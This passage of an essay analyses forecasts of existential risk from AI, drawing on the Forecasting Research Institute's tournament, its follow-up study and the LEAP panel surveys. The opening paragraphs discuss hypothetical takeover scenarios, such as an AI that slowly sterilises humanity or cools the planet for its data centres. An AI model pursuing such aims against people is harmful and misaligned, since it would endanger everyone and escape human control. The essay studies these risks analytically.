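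Blake thought people could already make the Earth uninhabitable by building several times as many nuclear weapons as exist now and setting them all off, but that if an AI tried to do this, people would notice and resist. Blake worried more about new viruses and poisons, because someone might make them cheaply and in secret. But Blake doubted that AI capable of building extinction-level technology would exist within 77 years.

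Blake also asked why an AI that could live forever would hurry, when it could sterilise humanity slowly. A moderator suggested that the expanding universe puts more resources out of reach every year, and that people might build a rival AI if the first one waited. Flint thought the expansion was a reason for the AI to leave Earth quickly, since nearly all those resources are elsewhere.

An AI might also kill everyone without hunting down the last survivors. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of possible causes, describes an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale and is indifferent to whether people survive. A remote valley would not protect people if the whole planet became too cold. A moderator asked Blake about a version of this in which AI cools the planet to suit its data centres. Blake agreed it was possible but thought it unlikely, and more like the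 plan of a human villain in a Bond film than something a superintelligence would end up doing.

FRI's forecasts allow a rough test of how much this argument explains. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, which could still leave some three billion survivors. The concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. These medians should have been close if the camps had disagreed mainly about the last survivors.

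The argument does explain part of the gap. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe, 20%, is about 63% of its figure for mass death, while the skeptics' 0.12% is only 12% of theirs. So the concerned participants seem to have thought that a disaster on this scale would usually finish humanity off, and the skeptics that it rarely would. With the concerned group's ratio, the skeptics' forecast for existential catastrophe would rise to about 0.6%, five times as high but still far below 20%. (This assumes that an existential catastrophe would nearly always involve mass death within five years. A slow extinction would not.)

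Some of the skeptics' 1% came from risks other than AI turning on people. Blake, who gave 1.5%, mentioned terrorists using AI to design a virus, and AI causing nuclear war by upsetting the balance of power. Blake also expected AI to be involved in almost any disaster of that size by then, except an asteroid strike.

### What the skeptics expected instead

From the skeptics' written reasoning and three follow-up calls, Rosenberg and colleagues put together a list of futures that the skeptics took more seriously than the concerned group did:

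- AI remains a tool, and changes the world in much the way the internet did.
- AI acts as an independent agent, but people or other AIs keep it under control, or it shares human values.
- People and AI evolve together and gradually merge.
- AI brings about a collapse through war, mass death or economic disaster, and humanity recovers. People then control AI or do without it.
- Powerful AI exists but people don't deploy it widely, because it costs too much or because they decide against it.

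Not all of these outcomes would be good. The collapse could kill billions of people before humanity recovered. A merger would be hard to classify. Under FRI's rules, it would not be an existential catastrophe if all humans chose to become digital beings, even though no biological humans would be left.

Non-deployment is the only item on this list that participants forecast separately. Skeptics put it at 20.4%, about five times the concerned group's 4%. This qualifies the agreement on powerful AI, since a good part of the skeptics' 90% is for AI that hardly anyone uses. Concerned participants thought that companies and governments had too much to gain from AI to hold back. Even if people held back until 2100, they might deploy it in 2130, which is one reason a skeptic might expect more trouble in the 22nd century than in this one.

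### How much of this is agreement?

Comparing the camps' odds on four questions shows where the gap narrows:

| Question | Concerned | Skeptics | Concerned odds as a multiple of skeptics' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 208 |
| Over 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 47 |
| Any of the six bad outcomes before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 6.5 |
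| Any of the six within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.6 |

On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the narrowing of the gap comes from widening the definition from existential catastrophe to the six bad outcomes while keeping the date at 2100. The rest comes from extending the period to a thousand years.

But under the wider definition, the skeptics were thinking mostly of miserable lives and the concerned group mostly of extinction. The skeptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction by 2100 add up to 0.06%, while those for very low well-being add up to 6.5%. For the concerned group, the same sums are 15.5% and 3%. Sums of medians are only rough, but these differences are large enough to show the pattern. Unlike extinction, very low well-being might not be permanent, since people living under a surveillance state might one day overthrow it.

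The longer period narrows the gap mainly because the skeptics' total rises from 7.6% to 30%, while the concerned group's rises by only five points. The choice of a thousand years is arbitrary, and over a longer period the skeptics' total might have overtaken the concerned group's. FRI didn't ask which of the six outcomes participants expected after 2100. The skeptics' later risk could be mostly extinction or mostly misery, so the survey doesn't show whether the two groups agree about extinction in the long run.

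Even the totals of 30% and 40% are less close than they look. The median skeptic gave a 70% chance of avoiding all six outcomes for a thousand years, which was higher than at least three-quarters of the concerned group's answers. There is also little reason to trust anyone's forecast for the 29th century, and many participants in both groups said they had little confidence in their long-range figures.

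The agreement about this century is more substantial. Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive, and the skeptics gave a 7.6% chance, about one in 13, that it would do terrible harm before 2100. More than half of that risk comes from people using AI against other people, so a skeptic with these forecasts has good reason to care about who controls AI and how they use it, even if they think there is almost no chance that AI itself will wipe everyone out by then.

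## Whether short-term accuracy favours either side

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but some of the tournament's questions had answers by 2025. AI improved faster than most participants had expected, and the superforecasters had expected the least. Someone who worries about AI might argue as follows:

- The experts forecast AI progress better than the superforecasters did.
- They did better because they understood AI better.
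- People who understand AI better over three years will also understand it better over 80.
- So the experts' higher estimate of extinction deserves more trust.

A skeptic can make the opposite argument, because superforecasters have the longer general record of accuracy. Both arguments can compare only the groups in the tournament. FRI has no tournament forecasts from the follow-up's concerned participants, so nobody knows how they would have scored.

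### How the two groups scored

In September 2025 FRI published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scores the 38 questions that had resolved by the middle of that year. FRI puts the total at 172, so more than three-quarters were still open. (McCluskey's total of 59 probably counts a question with several dates only once.)

According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field had nearly identical scores. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public.

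On AI alone, the experts did better. These are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

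The experts' advantage disappeared on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, but they were more accurate only in AI. That weakens the second step of the argument. The AI experts may have understood something the superforecasters missed, or specialists may tend to expect fast progress in their own subject, and AI happened to be the one where it occurred.

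If this doubt is set aside and the four AI results are treated as evidence about whom to trust, they favour the experts by somewhere between two to one and four to one. This range comes from counting the results as a single surprise, because all four depended largely on how fast language models improved after 2022. Multiplying the four separate ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that assumes the results are independent.

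Even that would change the estimated risk of extinction less than one might expect. Giving the AI experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equal weight produces 1.7%, and giving the experts three times the weight produces 2.3%. Ignoring the superforecasters produces 3%, so reweighting the two groups can't produce the much higher figures that the concerned participants gave in the follow-up.

### The Olympiad

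Participants in the tournament forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which the world's best secondary-school students attempt six hard problems. The experts' median answer was 2030 and the superforecasters' was 2035. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, five years earlier than the experts' median and ten years earlier than the superforecasters'.

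The figures of 2.3% and 8.6% are FRI's own, but participants were forecasting a year, not giving a yes-or-no forecast for 2025. The percentages presumably come from the range of years they considered possible.

A forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so one surprise proves little. The Olympiad result is more telling because the other three AI results also exceeded expectations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes an earlier experiment that Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH. The results fell at the far upper end of what they had thought possible.

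Forecasters have not always underestimated AI progress by this much. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast in a separate set was about right on a research engineering benchmark and an advanced mathematics benchmark, and fairly close on two others. It was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. Epoch attributes this partly to some respondents citing how hard the benchmark was instead of extending its trend.

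### Did accurate people fear AI more?

Comparing groups can hide differences between individuals, so FRI also sorted participants into quarters by accuracy and compared the quarters' estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was significant.

This is a fairly weak test, because 38 questions give only a rough measure of anybody's skill, and a rough measure makes a real correlation look smaller than it is. The kind of question matters as well. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or about quantities that changed slowly. Individual participants failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. (The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule either.)

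If forecasters can score well on a test by predicting that nothing will change, the test can't identify who is good at spotting when something will. Someone who dismissed every dramatic possibility would score well until one came true, and human extinction would be the most extreme break with the past. One might have expected people with low estimates of risk to do better on such a test, but they did not.

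The time span is also a problem. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. But 2100 was about 28,000 days away when the tournament closed.

Evidence on longer forecasts is scarce, for reasons Luke Muehlhauser gave in 2019 in a passage quoted by the blogger niplav. People who made long-range forecasts rarely put numbers on their confidence, often had little incentive to be accurate, and usually left nothing simple to compare their forecasts with. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls extending track records to long-range questions an open problem. The third step of the argument is therefore untested, though it may still be true.

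Research on AI forecasters gives a small reason to doubt that forecasting skill carries over from one kind of question to another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI gave AI systems conditional questions, about what would follow if something else happened first, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. People may not have the same weakness, but much of the argument about AI risk is conditional in this way.

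### Predicting the crowd

Another measure of skill in the tournament did seem to favour the skeptics. Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk, perhaps because they had thought harder about the question.

It may instead reflect the common habit of assuming that other people think roughly as we do. Take two imaginary superforecasters who know equally little about AI. One puts extinction at 0.3% and guesses that her colleagues' median will be 0.4%. The other puts it at 10% and, knowing that he is unusually worried, guesses that the median will be 4%. The actual median was 0.38%, so her guess is almost exactly right, while his is about ten times too high. Her accuracy doesn't reflect any knowledge of AI, and in a group of pessimists the same habit would have made him the better predictor.

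Someone can correctly predict a group's forecast even when that forecast is wrong. On the Olympiad question, anyone who predicted in 2022 that the superforecasters' median would be 2035 would have been right, although the median itself was ten years too late.

### What forecasters expect now

FRI's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), allows more frequent checks of forecasting accuracy. Since June 2025 it has run surveys, usually monthly, of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the AI industry, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions will resolve within a few years.

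AI has already overtaken some of these forecasts, as it did with the Olympiad. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented that the hard set contained only 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2's five was a less dramatic advance than it looks in percentage terms.

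A similar thing happened in spring 2026 with a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI can complete 80% of the time. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

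FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports these figures, also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how much AI would matter by 2040. The question used a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters moved further, which halved the gap between the groups.

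On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. The median forecaster in each group gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median superforecaster expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. FRI defines AGI as AI that outdoes a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

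Superforecasters also expected AI to match their forecasting skill sooner than the other groups did. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their median forecast that AI would beat FRI's superforecaster benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. By July 2026, FRI was reporting that several models were statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment, which has a commercial interest in the matter, replied in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems had been compared with human scores from 2024 that were never updated.

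A live contest gives some support to both sides. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from Metaculus finished slightly ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems, by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

The superforecasters were slow to anticipate AI progress in 2022, but this doesn't look like a fixed trait. They have raised their forecasts as AI improved, as good forecasters should, although predicting the improvement would have been better.

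### A percentage that was not a probability

LEAP's panel read three descriptions of AI in 2030, for slow, moderate and rapid progress. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is one of LEAP's best-known figures. But the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description as the best match at the end of 2030, so the 23% is a predicted share of the panel rather than the probability of rapid progress.

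A respondent's correct answer to the survey can differ completely from their own probability of rapid progress. Someone might be certain that progress will be moderate, and also certain that a quarter of the panel will wrongly call it rapid. Their correct answer is 25%, but their probability of rapid progress is zero. The blogger titotal argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the report had conflated three different questions and that the figure was therefore poor evidence of what experts believed. FRI corrected the wording.

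Critics also objected to the scenario descriptions. In the "slow" one, AI can handle about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and some household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Respondents who expected less progress had no lower option. One of FRI's researchers replied that "best match" covers slower worlds too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. The first point partly answers the objection about the missing option, but the second shows that respondents read the same description in very different ways.

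### New estimates of catastrophe

The closest thing to an update of the tournament's risk figures comes from a LEAP survey of May and June 2026, described in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked about AI causing the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. FRI's summary gives no new estimate for extinction. These are the median expert's answers:

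| AI catastrophe by | If progress to 2030 is slow | If progress to 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the tournament, the AI experts' median for catastrophe by 2100 was 12%. Comparing this with the new figures from LEAP doesn't show that experts have become less worried, because LEAP's experts include many people outside AI research and each new figure assumes a particular pace of progress. The panel's answers about the three scenarios also can't be used as weights to combine the columns into one overall forecast, because those answers are predicted shares of a vote.

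In the survey, the two groups agreed much more about smaller disasters. Superforecasters gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The most commonly expected causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure.

### What being wrong about AI progress counts against

A forecast of extinction from AI combines a judgment about how capable AI will become with a judgment about what happens then. The Olympiad tested only the judgment about capability. A skeptic whose forecast about mathematics was off by ten years could still be right that people will keep control of AI, or that it will have no reason to kill them.

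The skeptics in the follow-up study already saw a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100. If faster progress made them certain of it, and they changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

Earlier arrival also leaves more years for something to go wrong. Suppose a skeptic had expected dangerous AI in 2080, with a small, constant risk each year afterward, and now expects it in 2040. The period of danger before 2100 grows from 20 years to 60, which triples the risk from 0.12% to 0.36%. LEAP suggests a somewhat larger effect. Its median expert saw five times as much risk of catastrophe with rapid progress as with slow, which would raise the skeptic's 0.12% to 0.6%. Both figures are below 1%, and a skeptic could accept either without changing sides.

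But the surprises count against particular reasons for a low forecast. They weaken the view that recent progress was mostly hype, which McCluskey encountered among the tournament's superforecasters, and the argument that 2100 is too soon for the feared outcomes. In the follow-up, the skeptics' median forecasts for any of the six bad outcomes were 7.6% before 2100 and 12% in the century after. If everything they feared came 30 years earlier, and the later risk were spread evenly, nearly a third of that 12% would fall before 2100. This would raise their figure for this century to around 11%, though much of that would be the risk of misery or mass death rather than extinction.

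Gus's claim that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs is harder to judge, because a high benchmark score doesn't show how general the underlying ability is. The benchmark results barely affect the expectation that companies and governments would be slow to adopt AI, since none of these benchmarks measures adoption.

The surprises count most against extremely confident forecasts. Suppose a skeptic allows a 1% chance that their whole picture of AI is mistaken, and thinks the risk would be 10% in that case. This alone adds 0.1 percentage points to their forecast, about as much as the skeptics' median forecast. To stay at one in a million, as Participant 22 did, a skeptic would have to put the chance of such a mistake at no more than one in 100,000. That is difficult to defend after four results in a row that the typical superforecaster had given a chance of between about 2% and 20%.

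AI advances came earlier than forecast and nothing terrible followed, which skeptics might cite in their favour. This supports them very little, because most participants' forecasts of existential risk by 2030 were also very low.
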